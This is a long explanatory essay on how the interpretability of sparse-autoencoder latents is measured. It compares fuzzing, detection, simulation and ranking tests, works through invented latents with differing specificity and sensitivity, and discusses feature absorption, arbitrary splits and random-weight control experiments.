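The earlier sentence "The current editor grew up beside a lagoon" shows how the tests differ. The predictor expects the sea latent to fire on "lagoon", but it fires on "current". In simulation, the predictor is wrong about both words. In detection, the predictor correctly says that the latent fires somewhere in the sentence, but for the wrong reason. In fuzzing, if the markers are around "current", the predictor wrongly rejects them.

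Real latents can also score well on one test and poorly on another. Paulo and colleagues describe one in Gemma 2 9B whose label describes verbs that connect a subject to further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, where 0.5 is chance. The predictor readily accepted a marked "is", but couldn't identify which sentences containing such a verb would activate the latent. Another latent responds to web addresses that contain a query. It scored 0.97 on fuzzing, where the predictor only had to recognise that the marked text was a web address. It scored 0.19 on simulation, where the predictor had to identify which parts of the address activate the latent.

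Across 800 labels, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation and 0.73 with detection, while detection and simulation correlated at only 0.44. People also rated how well 81 labels described particular texts, on a four-point scale from unrelated to fully accurate. Their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. However, the raters judged each label with the text in front of them and didn't have to predict anything.

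Fuzzing and detection are also much cheaper than simulation. With Llama 3.1 70B as the predictor, scoring 100,000 latents on 100 texts each costs roughly $600 to $700, compared with at least $3,600 for simulation. The lower cost matters for the definition because researchers can afford more texts per latent, enough to cover the whole activation range. Paulo and colleagues typically used 100 texts that activate the latent, ten from each activation decile, and 100 that don't.

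Whether a label passes can depend on which silent texts are chosen. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but a predictor using it will rarely make mistakes on random silent texts, because few of them contain "stop". Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest drawing silent texts from latents that point in similar directions. They cite work showing that many current labels fail to distinguish between such latents.

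### Which example activates it most

Zhang and Wang object that a test on random text may contain nothing to predict. They imagine a latent that fires only on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, which make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 540 tokens has about a 95% chance of containing no firings. On such a sample, a predictor whose label mentions only Socrates would predict no firings and get a perfect score, even though the label omits Los Angeles. Conversely, if a latent fires on nearly every token, the test can't reveal false alarms.

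The objection is correct for purely random text, but the studies above mostly avoid it by adding text on which the latent fires. In a detection test with 100 texts on which the latent fires (50 about Socrates and 50 about Los Angeles) and 100 on which it doesn't, the Socrates label would score 75% because it misses the texts about Los Angeles.

Their second objection is that the 0-to-10 scale used in simulation depends on the latent's single highest activation. If the sea latent, which normally peaks at 9.8, once reached 98, then "ocean" at 9.8 and "harbour" at 5.2 would both round to 1, and "wave" at 2.3 would round to 0. This would erase most of the differences that the predictor is supposed to predict.

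Their own test, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), avoids both problems by having the predictor rank examples. A language model first writes a label of at most 15 words from the 20 text sequences that activate the latent most. It then answers 20 questions. In each, it uses the label to rank three examples by activation (one low, one medium and one high) without seeing the values. The score is the share of questions with all three in the right order. Random guessing would score about 17% on average.

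A predictor who always recognised the weakest example but had to guess between the other two would score 50%. If a latent's strength means nothing beyond on and off, even a perfect label can't be expected to do better than that. The sampling may also make the task harder, because the paper's appendix describes the high and middle groups as two successive batches of 20 sequences from the upper half of the ranking. If a latent fires in thousands of sequences, those two batches could have almost the same activations, and a good label wouldn't help the predictor order them.

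The "dominance" in the test's name is a latent's average share of the total activation on a token. Zhang and Wang sample latents from four bands of dominance because a misleading label does more harm when the latent makes up much of the model's activity. Across more than 600 autoencoders, the most dominant quarter of latents averaged 61.8% and the rest 64.1%. They conclude that dominant latents are less monosemantic. The average difference is small, but it was larger in some autoencoder designs, up to 5.9 points.

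#### Reversing the label

Zhang and Wang compared DAME with other scoring rules on 80 artificial features whose behaviour they fixed in advance. Each responds strongly to one kind of scene, moderately to another and not at all to a third. They wrote two labels for each feature, a correct one and one that swapped the strong and moderate scenes. A good scoring rule should give the correct label the better score.

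| Scoring rule | Features for which the correct label scored higher |
|---|---|
| Ranking three examples (DAME) | 80 of 80 |
| Predicting binned magnitudes | 67 of 80 |
| Yes-or-no tests, including an adaptation of fuzzing | at most 22 of 80 |

The poor result for yes-or-no tests follows almost directly from the design. Both labels predict firing on the same inputs, so a test that only covers firing can't distinguish them. This should produce mostly ties, but with a tie counted as half a win, the reversed label won more often than the correct one in two of the three yes-or-no tests, and it isn't clear why. The experiment shows that DAME detects errors about strength. Whether such errors matter for real latents depends on whether the strength of their activations means anything, which the evidence from weak activations doesn't settle.

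### People as predictors

In nearly all of these experiments the predictor is a language model, because people would take far too long to make hundreds of predictions for each of thousands of latents. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method meant to stop autoencoders from scattering one concept over several latents. To check that GPT-5-mini was a reasonable judge of the results, the researchers had three people repeat part of its work.

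The three participants, recruited at a university, each worked through 30 latents. For each latent, they read snippets with the firing words highlighted, ordered by strength, and summarised what it responds to in one sentence of at most 30 words. They then identified in which of 15 new texts the latent should fire on at least one word. Each participant made 450 predictions in total.

The participants' answers matched GPT-5-mini's in 97.3% of cases, and the scores derived from people and from the model had an average correlation of 0.74. Both figures measure agreement with GPT-5-mini, not how often the participants were right about the latent. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was about 92% across the autoencoders of the two types in the user study. If it was equally accurate on these 30 latents, the participants' accuracy must have been between about 89% and 95%.

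The participants also had more than a label to go on, because they had just seen the snippets and written the label themselves, so they could remember details they had left out. GPT-5-mini had only a label written by another model. In the paper's example, the label describes round or circular shapes, and one of the new texts mentions "the eleventh round" of a competition. A participant who remembered that every highlighted "round" described a shape might confidently reject this text, while a predictor with only the label has to guess whether it covers this use of the word. Jin and colleagues could have tested whether a label alone is enough for a person by giving each participant's labels to another participant.

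### Three possible causes of a low score

A predictor can fail because the latent has no simple pattern, because the label describes the pattern badly, or because the predictor misapplies a good label. The score alone doesn't distinguish between these. The following invented latents all end up with the same result on a yes-or-no test:

| Latent | Accuracy with the best possible short label | Accuracy with the label actually written | Share of texts where the predictor misapplies the label | Final score |
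|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77% | 77% | 0% | 77% |
| B | 95% | 77% | 0% | 77% |
| C | 95% | 95% | 20% | 77% |

The middle columns are calculated for a predictor who never misapplies the label. For latent C, the predictor is right when the label is right and applied properly (0.95 × 0.8), or when the label is wrong and misapplied so that the two errors cancel (0.05 × 0.2). Only latent A is hard to interpret.

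A latent's score can depend heavily on its label. Paulo and colleagues had Llama label the same latents twice, once from their strongest examples and once from examples across the whole activation range. For one latent, the first label was about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, and scored 0.74 on detection. The second also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and scored 0.93. For another latent, the strongest examples gave the better label, which was about food and leftovers and scored 0.89. The label from the whole range vaguely described prepositions and articles and scored 0.54. A study that used only one of these sampling methods would have underrated one of the two latents.

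The score also depends on which model makes the predictions. Smaller models give lower fuzzing and detection scores, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives higher simulation scores on average than Llama 3.1 70B. Zhang and Wang report that OpenAI's scores were lower for neurons in larger models. That could mean that those neurons have more meanings, or that GPT-4 was worse at describing and simulating what they respond to.

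Other latents have a simple effect on the model's output, but a predictor who knew that effect would still struggle to say where they fire. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next, which is hard to recognise from the preceding text, and its detection score was only 0.6.

Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing one of the three and keeping the others fixed. Paulo and colleagues got a median fuzzing score of 0.76 with real labels and 0.51 with random ones, so their predictor was clearly using the labels. The median was 0.55 when they used latents from an untrained autoencoder but wrote and tested the labels in the same way, so most of the gap between 0.55 and 0.76 must come from the latents themselves.

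A high score is easier to interpret than a low one, because the latent, the label and the predictor must all have worked reasonably well on the texts tested. A latent with a high score may still have more than one meaning, since an accurate label can list two.

Comparisons between groups of latents are safer than single scores, but they still depend on which models write the labels and make the predictions. Zhang and Wang repeated their comparison of dominant and other latents on six autoencoders, using Mistral-7B and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol in all four combinations of labeler and predictor. Dominant latents scored lower on average in every combination, but the gap varied. It was 11.3 points when Mistral did both tasks, 18.8 when GPT-5.6 Sol did both, and only 3 to 4 when one model predicted from the other's labels.

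## How a latent passes one test and fails another

Two studies can test the same latent, reach opposite verdicts and both be right. Four hypothetical latents, P, Q, R and S, show how. Each fires on 1,000 tokens in a million-token corpus.

### Four invented latents

Latent P has the label "words about the sea". The label fits 900 of P's 1,000 firings, and the other 100 are spread evenly from its weakest activations to its strongest. But the text contains 2,000 words about the sea, so P misses 1,100 of them.

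| | Fits the label | Doesn't fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P fires | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| P is silent | 1,100 | 997,900 | 999,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Specificity is the share of a latent's firings that its label fits, which for P is 900 / 1,000, or 90%. Sensitivity is the share of label-fitting text on which the latent fires, which for P is 900 / 2,000, or 45%. Machine learning researchers usually call these precision and recall. Statisticians, however, use "specificity" to mean the share of non-fitting cases on which a detector does not fire. P would score 997,900 / 998,000, or 99.99%, by that definition, and almost any latent that rarely fires would score similarly high.

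A rater who looks at examples of P firing has little reason to doubt the label. Nine in ten examples fit it, more than the 80% rule requires, and the display contains few of the sea words that P misses.

In detection scoring, a predictor uses the label to say which items activate the latent, and the items include some on which latent P doesn't fire. Suppose the test uses 100 tokens on which P fires and 100 random tokens on which it doesn't. The label fits 90 of the tokens on which P fires, so the predictor gets those 90 right. The label also fits 1,100 of the 999,000 tokens on which P doesn't fire, or 0.11%. A random 100 of these will include about 0.1 that the label fits, on average, so the predictor gets about 99.9 right. Its accuracy is 189.9 / 200, or about 95%.

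If the researchers instead choose the silent tokens so that half of them fit the label, the predictor still gets 90 of the firing tokens right, but wrongly predicts that P will fire on 50 of the silent ones. Its accuracy drops to (90 + 50) / 200, or 70%, although neither P nor its label has changed.

Longer items don't solve the problem. If the missed sea words are scattered at random, a 32-token snippet where the latent doesn't fire has only about a 3.5% chance of containing one. Accuracy with randomly chosen snippets of this kind would still be about 93%.

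A hypothetical latent, Q, has the label "words about cooking" and fires on 1,000 tokens in a text. The label fits all of the 100 strongest firings but only 400 of the other 900, so Q's specificity is 50%. Q fires on every cooking word in the text, so its sensitivity is 100%. A rater who sees only the strongest examples will find Q flawless, while one who checks the whole activation range will reject it. Detection accuracy, which measures how well a predictor can use the label to tell firing tokens from silent ones, also depends on the sampling. If the test uses 100 firing tokens from the strongest tenth and 100 random silent tokens, the predictor gets them all right. If the firing tokens come from the whole range instead, it gets only 50 of them right, along with all 100 silent tokens, and its accuracy is 75%.

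In the intruder test, all four firing examples fit P's label in 66% of questions, so a rater who knows the theme can identify the intruder. In another 29%, one firing example doesn't fit, and the rater has to guess between it and the intruder. Including the rarer questions with two or more misfits, this rater would be right 82% of the time. For Q, the same rater would be right every time in the top decile but only about 35% of the time in the others, if the misfits there are evenly spread, for an average of 42%.

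Raters find the intruder for latent R four times in five, but nobody has managed to write a short label that predicts where R fires. R might respond to a prose rhythm that people notice in four examples side by side but can't name. The best label so far, "literary writing", gives a detection accuracy of 55%. Specificity and sensitivity compare a latent with a label, so we would learn little about R from them until someone finds a better label.

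Latent S fires on all French text and on every digit 7, equally often, and on nothing else. The label "French text or the digit 7" perfectly predicts when it fires. But its strongest firings have two unrelated themes, and neither covers 80% of them. A rater who picks the unmatched example in the intruder test would be right about 75% of the time, as with any latent that has two equally common meanings.

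| Test | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One theme in the strongest examples | Yes | Yes | Yes, but unnamed | No |
| One meaning from weak to strong | Mostly | No | Unclear | No |
| Short label | Yes | Yes, for strong firings | No | Only with "or" |
| Intruder accuracy | 82% | 42% | 80% | 75% |
| Detection, random silent items | 95% | 75% | 55% | 100% |
| Detection, half the silent items fit the label | 70% | – | – | – |
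| Specificity | 90% | 50% | – | 100% |
| Sensitivity | 45% | 100% | – | 100% |

A dash means that a test doesn't apply, either because the latent has no adequate label (R) or because no silent text fits its label (Q and S).

S does best on tests of whether a label predicts firing, but fails tests of whether there is one concept. P's weakness is easier to overlook because only two of the eight rows show it. P would pass in the kinds of studies that Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe in *A is for Absorption*. They point out that most research on the interpretability of latents looks at the strongest examples, and that some more rigorous studies measure precision but not recall.

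### Rating how well the label fits

Claude 3 Opus rated the Golden Gate Bridge latent using a four-point rubric that Templeton and colleagues wrote to measure specificity. They checked some of the ratings by hand.

| Score | Match between the label and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | None anywhere in the passage |
| 1 | Vague, or only with words far from the highlighted ones |
| 2 | Loose, or with words near the highlighted ones |
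| 3 | The label clearly identifies the highlighted text |

Three other latents, labeled brain sciences, popular tourist attractions, and transit infrastructure, were rated on the same rubric. As with the bridge latent, strong activations got high ratings, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened. The text that weakly activated the transit latent included mechanical instructions about which holes to use for particular parts, and these holes perhaps have something in common with tunnels.

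The researchers chose these four latents because they were easy to interpret. In a separate comparison, randomly chosen latents were significantly more specific than neurons in the preceding layer, so the advantage over neurons isn't limited to those four.

On a four-point scale, a latent's specificity depends on which scores count as fitting. If its 1,000 firings received 300 threes, 200 twos, 200 ones and 300 zeros, its specificity would be 30% if only threes count, 50% if twos also count, and 70% if ones do too. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates from the published graph that fewer than 10% of the bridge latent's activations are strong enough for its name to describe them well. By that estimate, the bridge latent resembles Q.

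Templeton and colleagues aren't very concerned about low specificity at weak activations. They report that setting activations below a threshold to zero can make latents more specific without making the autoencoder's reconstruction much worse. This partly supports the view that weak activations matter little, although a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a small effect on the model's predictions.

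Such a threshold can also reduce sensitivity. If we kept only Q's 100 strongest firings, its specificity would rise from 50% to 100%. But it would fire on only 100 of the 500 cooking words, so its sensitivity would fall from 100% to 20%. Reporting only specificity would show the improvement and leave out the drop in sensitivity.

### Whether the latent fires when it should

How much low sensitivity matters depends partly on what researchers want from a latent. Bricken and colleagues put more effort into showing specificity than sensitivity because they consider it more important for ruling out polysemanticity. By this reasoning P is acceptable, because a latent that fires only in one rare context can't be responding to several unrelated ones, even if it misses half the instances of that context.

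In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) use a stricter working definition, which requires that an interpretable latent activate reliably in response to a human concept and that manipulating it change the corresponding concept in the output. P fails the first requirement. It would also make a poor monitor, because a latent with P's sensitivity would miss more than half of the harmful requests it was used to detect.

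Sensitivity is harder to measure than specificity because researchers need a fair sample of text containing the concept, including text on which the latent does not fire. For specificity, they only have to look at text on which it fires. Templeton and colleagues say they had trouble producing text for a sensitivity test without bias. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge latent fired strongly on every version and had the highest average activation of any latent. But these sentences name and describe the bridge, so they are among the easiest cases.

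*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* proposes searching a large body of text for the words "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the latent's activation on each occurrence. The post calls this a test of specificity, but it would measure sensitivity, because it selects text that mentions the concept and then checks whether the latent fires. The test would be easy to run and would include less obvious passages than an encyclopedia's opening sentence.

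#### Finding text that fits the label

When a concept has no fixed wording, researchers can ask a language model to find text about it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a preliminary experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for each of the same four concepts, scoring their relevance to the concept from 0 to 10. The researchers then checked whether the latent fired anywhere in the relevant snippets. Claude only had to recognise the concept, without imagining all the ways people might write about it.

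The researchers found too little text about the Golden Gate Bridge to measure that latent. The other three latents didn't match their concepts perfectly. The researchers found some evidence that several latents together represent a broad topic, but they couldn't tell whether this explained all the mismatches.

This method still depends on the label. If the label is broader than what the latent responds to, the snippets will include text that doesn't activate it.

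#### Writing text that resembles the examples

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure a latent's sensitivity without using labels. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 short snippets on which the latent fires, including the ten with its highest activations, and have it write ten new texts like them. If the snippets all mention watermelons, for example, a new text might be about a pregnant woman who craves watermelon. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

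The main experiment used an autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. The researchers sampled 10,000 latents and kept 2,061. They dropped those with fewer than 15 firing examples in two million tokens and those that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was cut short. Most of the remaining latents had high sensitivity.

An automated test of labels gave 1,347 of these latents an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. These are real latents that, like P, do well on one test and poorly on the other. Across all 2,061 latents, the correlation between sensitivity and the interpretability score was only 0.24.

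With ten texts per latent, individual scores are rough. A latent that fires on 80% of such texts would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time by chance, so some of the 82 may be more sensitive than their scores indicate. But latents with good sensitivity would almost never score 0.2 or less, so the 23 are stronger evidence. The filtering could also have made the 6% too high or too low, because it removed rare latents and those that depend on longer passages.

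A latent might also score badly because GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check this, annotators compared texts with a latent's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as "indistinguishable" from the examples, and only one as unrelated. They rated 83% of the real texts that did activate the latent as "indistinguishable". Poor imitations therefore explain few of the failures, although the comparison with real text rests on only 24 cases.

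Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. It was 0.92 to 0.94 for autoencoders with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. Smaller autoencoders of seven types showed the same trend. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger dictionaries had more interpretable latents, so someone choosing an autoencoder by interpretability scores could end up with less sensitive latents.

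### Cases that go to another latent

A latent may miss part of a concept because other latents respond to that part. Bricken and colleagues found this with a latent that fires quite specifically on base64 strings. Its correlation with a computed rule for recognising such strings was only 0.38. Similar comparisons gave 0.55 for a Hebrew latent, 0.74 for an Arabic one and 0.8 for a DNA one.

Correlation combines specificity and sensitivity. When a latent and its label are both rare and each is simply present or absent, the correlation is close to

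$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{specificity} \times \text{sensitivity}}$$

For P, this gives √(0.9 × 0.45), or about 0.64. If the base64 latent were either on or off and fired only when the rule was satisfied, a correlation of 0.38 would mean a sensitivity of 0.38², or about 14%. The real activations vary in strength, which also lowers the correlation, so the latent's sensitivity is probably higher.

Bricken and colleagues think the main problem is that the rule is too broad. It also accepts hexadecimal strings, which contain only digits and the letters A to F and have their own latent. Even within base64, the latent fires mainly on letters, and a second latent fires mainly on digits. A third responds to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. In a smaller dictionary of 512 latents, one latent covered all three cases.

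Separating letters from digits is useful to the language model because its tokenizer would join two neighbouring digits into one token. After a single digit, the next token therefore can't start with a digit, so the digit latent gives digits much lower logit weights. A rater who knows about the digit latent has a good explanation for the gaps in the first latent.

#### Absorption

Chanin's team studied latents that seem to detect a word's first letter. In one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.81. Yet it does not fire on "short". Latent 1085 fires instead. It responds to variants of the word "short", and its direction also contains some of the direction for "starts with S".

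Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the latent for "short" has absorbed part of the more general concept. They tested whether the model relies on the absorbed part. Switching off latent 1085 affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

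Absorption happens because training penalises the sum of the latents' activations. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions, and the token "short" contains both at strength 1. Two separate latents, each with an activation of 1, can reconstruct the token perfectly, and their activations sum to 2. One latent that points along the combined direction can also reconstruct it perfectly, with an activation of √2, or about 1.4. Using the combined latent and leaving the "starts with S" latent inactive on "short" therefore lowers the sum by about 0.6.

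The researchers reproduced this with artificial data. They trained an autoencoder on four known concepts, including a general one that appeared in 25% of inputs and a narrower one that appeared in 5%, always alongside the general one. The latent for the general concept learned to fire when that concept was present without the narrower one. It therefore did not fire on a fifth of the inputs containing the general concept, so its sensitivity was 80%, although its specificity was 100%. When the concepts appeared independently, the autoencoder learned all four correctly.

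The researchers found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Their measure counts a case only if the first-letter latents don't activate at all, a simple classifier trained on the model's activity still detects the letter, and one other latent affects the answer clearly more than any other. It misses cases where several latents share the absorbed concept, so the researchers think it underestimates how often absorption occurs.

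Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer latents active on each token. First-letter latents also tended to have high precision and low recall in very sparse autoencoders, and low precision and high recall in less sparse ones. A researcher who trains a very sparse autoencoder is therefore more likely to get latents like P.

A rater who sees only examples where the latent fires can't detect absorption. The display for latent 6510 would contain many words that start with S, and the rater wouldn't notice that "short" was missing.

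#### Arbitrary splits

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) look for a related problem they call incoherent splitting, in which two latents divide a concept along a boundary that makes no conceptual sense. Their tool, also called DECODE, shows experts the examples of two similar latents together. One expert noticed that latent 13143 fired on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while latent 13256 fired only on "state". The "sta" latent seemed to cover every such word except "state".

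Both labels accurately described their latents' examples, so a rater who examined each latent separately would have passed both. Automated scores are unlikely to reveal the gap either. The study's detection test has the same weakness as the test that gave P 95%, because it uses randomly chosen text on which the latent doesn't activate, and most of that text won't contain "state".

A latent for "state" is reasonable by itself, since the word is common and has its own meanings. But it is odd that the "sta" latent doesn't fire on "state", which looks much like absorption.

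Three experts used DECODE on 16,384 latents from Gemma 2 9B. Each judged between 59 and 79 pairs by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. Their sessions identified 57, 18 and 42 latents in incoherent splits, at most 0.35% of the total. This suggests that such splits are rare, but the counts are probably too low. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a set of latents that one of them had labeled more slowly with the help of a language model. The experts' sessions had found only 23% to 44% of the incoherent splits in that set.

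By default, the tool also shows experts only pairs of latents whose directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.40, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. In the absorption example, the direction of the "short" latent had a similarity of only 0.12 to the "starts with S" direction, so the tool would probably hide a pair like that.

### When the label should be narrower

Low sensitivity can also result from a label that is too broad. Templeton and colleagues suggest that many latents represent something more specific than people can tell from the displays, especially when the concept is abstract. Such a latent wouldn't respond reliably to text chosen to fit its label, but it might respond very reliably to the subset that matches the more specific concept.

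Suppose P really responds to words about the sea in stories. The label "words about the sea in stories" fits 950 tokens, and P fires on 880 of them. With this label, specificity falls from 90% to 88%, but sensitivity rises from 45% to 93% (880 / 950).

Whether a test favours this better label depends on the silent items:

| Silent items in the test | "Words about the sea" | "Words about the sea in stories" |
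|---|---|---|
| Random | 95% | 94% |
| Half are words about the sea | 70% | 92% |

The predictor with the narrower label scores 92%. It gets 88 of the 100 firing tokens right. Only 70 of the 1,100 sea words that P misses are in stories, so the predictor is wrong about roughly 3 of the 50 sea words among the silent tokens. It gets the other 50 silent tokens right, for a total of 88 + 47 + 50 = 185 out of 200. With random silent tokens, the broader label scores slightly higher, so researchers who used that test to choose between the labels would keep the worse one.

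The narrower label "letters in base64 strings" describes the base64 latent better than "base64" and excludes many of the tokens that don't activate it. Tian and colleagues found less direct evidence that labels can be too broad. When they added automatically written labels to GPT-4.1-mini's instructions, the texts it wrote became less likely to activate the latents. After inspecting some of the texts, they concluded that the labels were sometimes too general and imprecise.

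Their test allows for narrow latents to some extent, because GPT-4.1-mini imitates the examples and can copy any restriction it detects. If all of P's examples came from stories, the new texts probably would too, and P could score well. The latents that still scored badly must have either arbitrary gaps or restrictions that neither GPT-4.1-mini nor the annotators detected. We can't tell which from the annotators' answers, because two texts may look the same to a person and still differ in a way that affects the model.

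Researchers could defend any latent by narrowing its label enough. "Words that start with S, except 'short'" describes latent 6510 better than "words that start with S", and excluding every other missed word would improve the label further. But such a list only records exceptions that someone has already found, while "words about the sea in stories" also predicts what P will do with sea words that nobody has tested. Researchers can check whether a narrower label predicts new cases by writing it from one set of text and scoring it on another, including items that fit the broader label but don't activate the latent.

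Researchers can avoid the dispute about labels by using artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates data from known concepts, matches each latent to the concept it fits best, and calculates precision, recall and F1 from when the latent and the concept are active. Low recall on this benchmark can't result from a badly worded label, because the benchmark doesn't use labels. For latents from a real language model, researchers have no list of the true concepts, so they have to rule out a narrower label before they attribute low recall to the latent.

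## Whether the tests measure the reader's understanding or the model's computation

Researchers can't list a language model's true concepts partly because they disagree about what would count as one. Some call a latent interpretable if people can understand what it responds to. Others want to know whether the latent is a real unit of the model's computation, and they treat a rater's judgment as evidence about that.

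Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models really consist of features or features are just a convenient description, but they think finding similar features in different models suggests that features exist beyond any one model. They also want people to be able to make sense of both when a latent fires and what it does to later parts of the model, and they want the two interpretations to be consistent. The logit ratings in their rubric address the latent's effect on later parts of the model.

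The two views will mostly agree if the model's own units happen to make sense to people. The post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* calls this the monosemanticity assumption and says that much work on sparse autoencoders relies on it. Some evidence suggests the assumption is roughly right. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.71 between monosemanticity and stability, a structural property of units, across 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder. Even with that correlation, some stable units could mean nothing to a person.

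### Which criteria define monosemanticity

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria that researchers use for a monosemantic unit:

- it fires on a coherent set of inputs
- it reliably detects a particular concept
- it has a short description
- it plays a single causal role in the model's computation
- nobody can split it into smaller components.

The paper argues that only two conditions define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting the unit further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. These are more careful versions of the last two criteria. Some of the other criteria are inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic, and some only make the unit easier for people to understand. Coherent inputs presumably belong to the first group and a short description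 to the second.

A toy case that Bricken and colleagues use for another purpose shows how far a neuron's usefulness to the model can differ from a rater's verdict. Suppose a model sees four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token, and has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires on two contexts.

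If A is song lyrics and B is dates, a rater will call this neuron polysemantic. But the model treats the two contexts identically, so the neuron arguably carries one variable, "A or B". Splitting it would improve an explanation of what makes the neuron fire, but not an explanation of the model's output. The verdict therefore depends on what the explanation is for, which the phrase "at the chosen level of detail" doesn't specify.

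The condition about splitting also rules out only units that are too broad. The latent for "sta" words other than "state" is too narrow, so only the other condition could rule it out.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, likewise argue that a label which predicts activations doesn't confirm a latent's causal role. In their main example, activity in one layer predicts whether a model will refuse a request, but that layer may not compute the refusal, because something in an earlier layer may influence both. To find out, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the refusals change. Even then, they learn only what happens under the conditions they tested. Joshi and colleagues say that determining what a latent means would require evidence about what the model would have done on the same prompt under a change that nobody made, and that such claims are largely impossible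 to verify without controlled supervision. If they are right, researchers may rarely be able to confirm a latent's causal role, even though they know in principle what evidence would do so.

### Human judgment as the standard

Zhang and Wang want explanations to reflect the model's computation accurately and to be understandable to people, so they require the units in an explanation to be interpretable to humans. Accuracy alone isn't enough. Suppose a model reads "Socrates is human; all humans are mortal; therefore Socrates is mortal", and a researcher correctly finds that its prediction depends on the token "Socrates". The researcher still doesn't know whether the model is responding to the name, the capital letter, the subject of the premise or the token's role in the argument.

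One of Zhang and Wang's requirements, that few latents be active on any input, concerns only the reader. Nobody could use an explanation with a thousand terms, even if every term had a clear meaning. But Zhang and Wang treat the reader's verdict as provisional. For a real language model, they count a label's success at predicting activations as evidence of monosemanticity, and this evidence depends on the test text, the models used and how finely the researcher divides concepts.

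Paulo and Belrose's definition is more purely about human understanding. Under it, a latent that had no effect on the model's output could still be interpretable, as long as a person could recognise the text that activates it. That is a reasonable use of the word, but someone who reports that 80% of latents are interpretable hasn't yet said anything about what the model learned. Researchers can test how large the gap is between interpretability and what the model learned by running the same procedure on a model that has learned nothing.

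### Models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three versions of each with random weights. The first version was the model before any training. For the second, they replaced all the trained weights with random numbers of similar size. For the third, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input.

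They also needed a case that should fail, so they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random numbers. The same word therefore got different numbers each time it occurred.

Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder and took the fuzzing test, in which it judges whether marked tokens fit the label. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked text above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. The randomised models scored much closer to the trained ones than to the case designed to fail. The paper shows the scores as curves, and an online summary of it gives these values for the largest model:

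| Model | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|
| Trained | 0.79 |
| Three randomised versions | 0.87–0.88 |
| Trained, with inconsistent embeddings | 0.50 |

A randomised model can score this well because it still processes the same word fairly consistently. The word "small" enters the model as the same list of numbers each time, and the random weights turn it into another list that an autoencoder can learn to detect. One latent from a randomised model fired on "small" in all the examples shown. Another fired on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". A person would see this pattern at once, but Llama's label vaguely described nouns and adjectives "found in various contexts".

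Heap and colleagues measured how far a latent spreads its activation over different tokens with the entropy

$$H=-\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation, across its strongest examples, that falls on token $t$. With logarithms to base 2, a latent that fires only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from early to late layers. In randomised models it stayed low. In the largest model, latents from the randomised versions tended to score worse the more tokens they responded to, while some latents from the trained version responded to many tokens and still scored well. The average score hides this difference.

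A high average score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned concepts, since a model that has learned nothing gets one too. The results don't undermine the narrower claim that people can understand the latents. "Fires on 'small'" is easy to understand, and it accurately describes a latent from the randomised model. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in randomised ones, and they tested only one family of models with one labeler.

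Bricken and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion from their own control, the model with shuffled weights. That model's autoencoder had many single-token latents, but it also had others that fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as code or LaTeX (a typesetting language). The researchers couldn't find interpretations of these other latents that made much sense.

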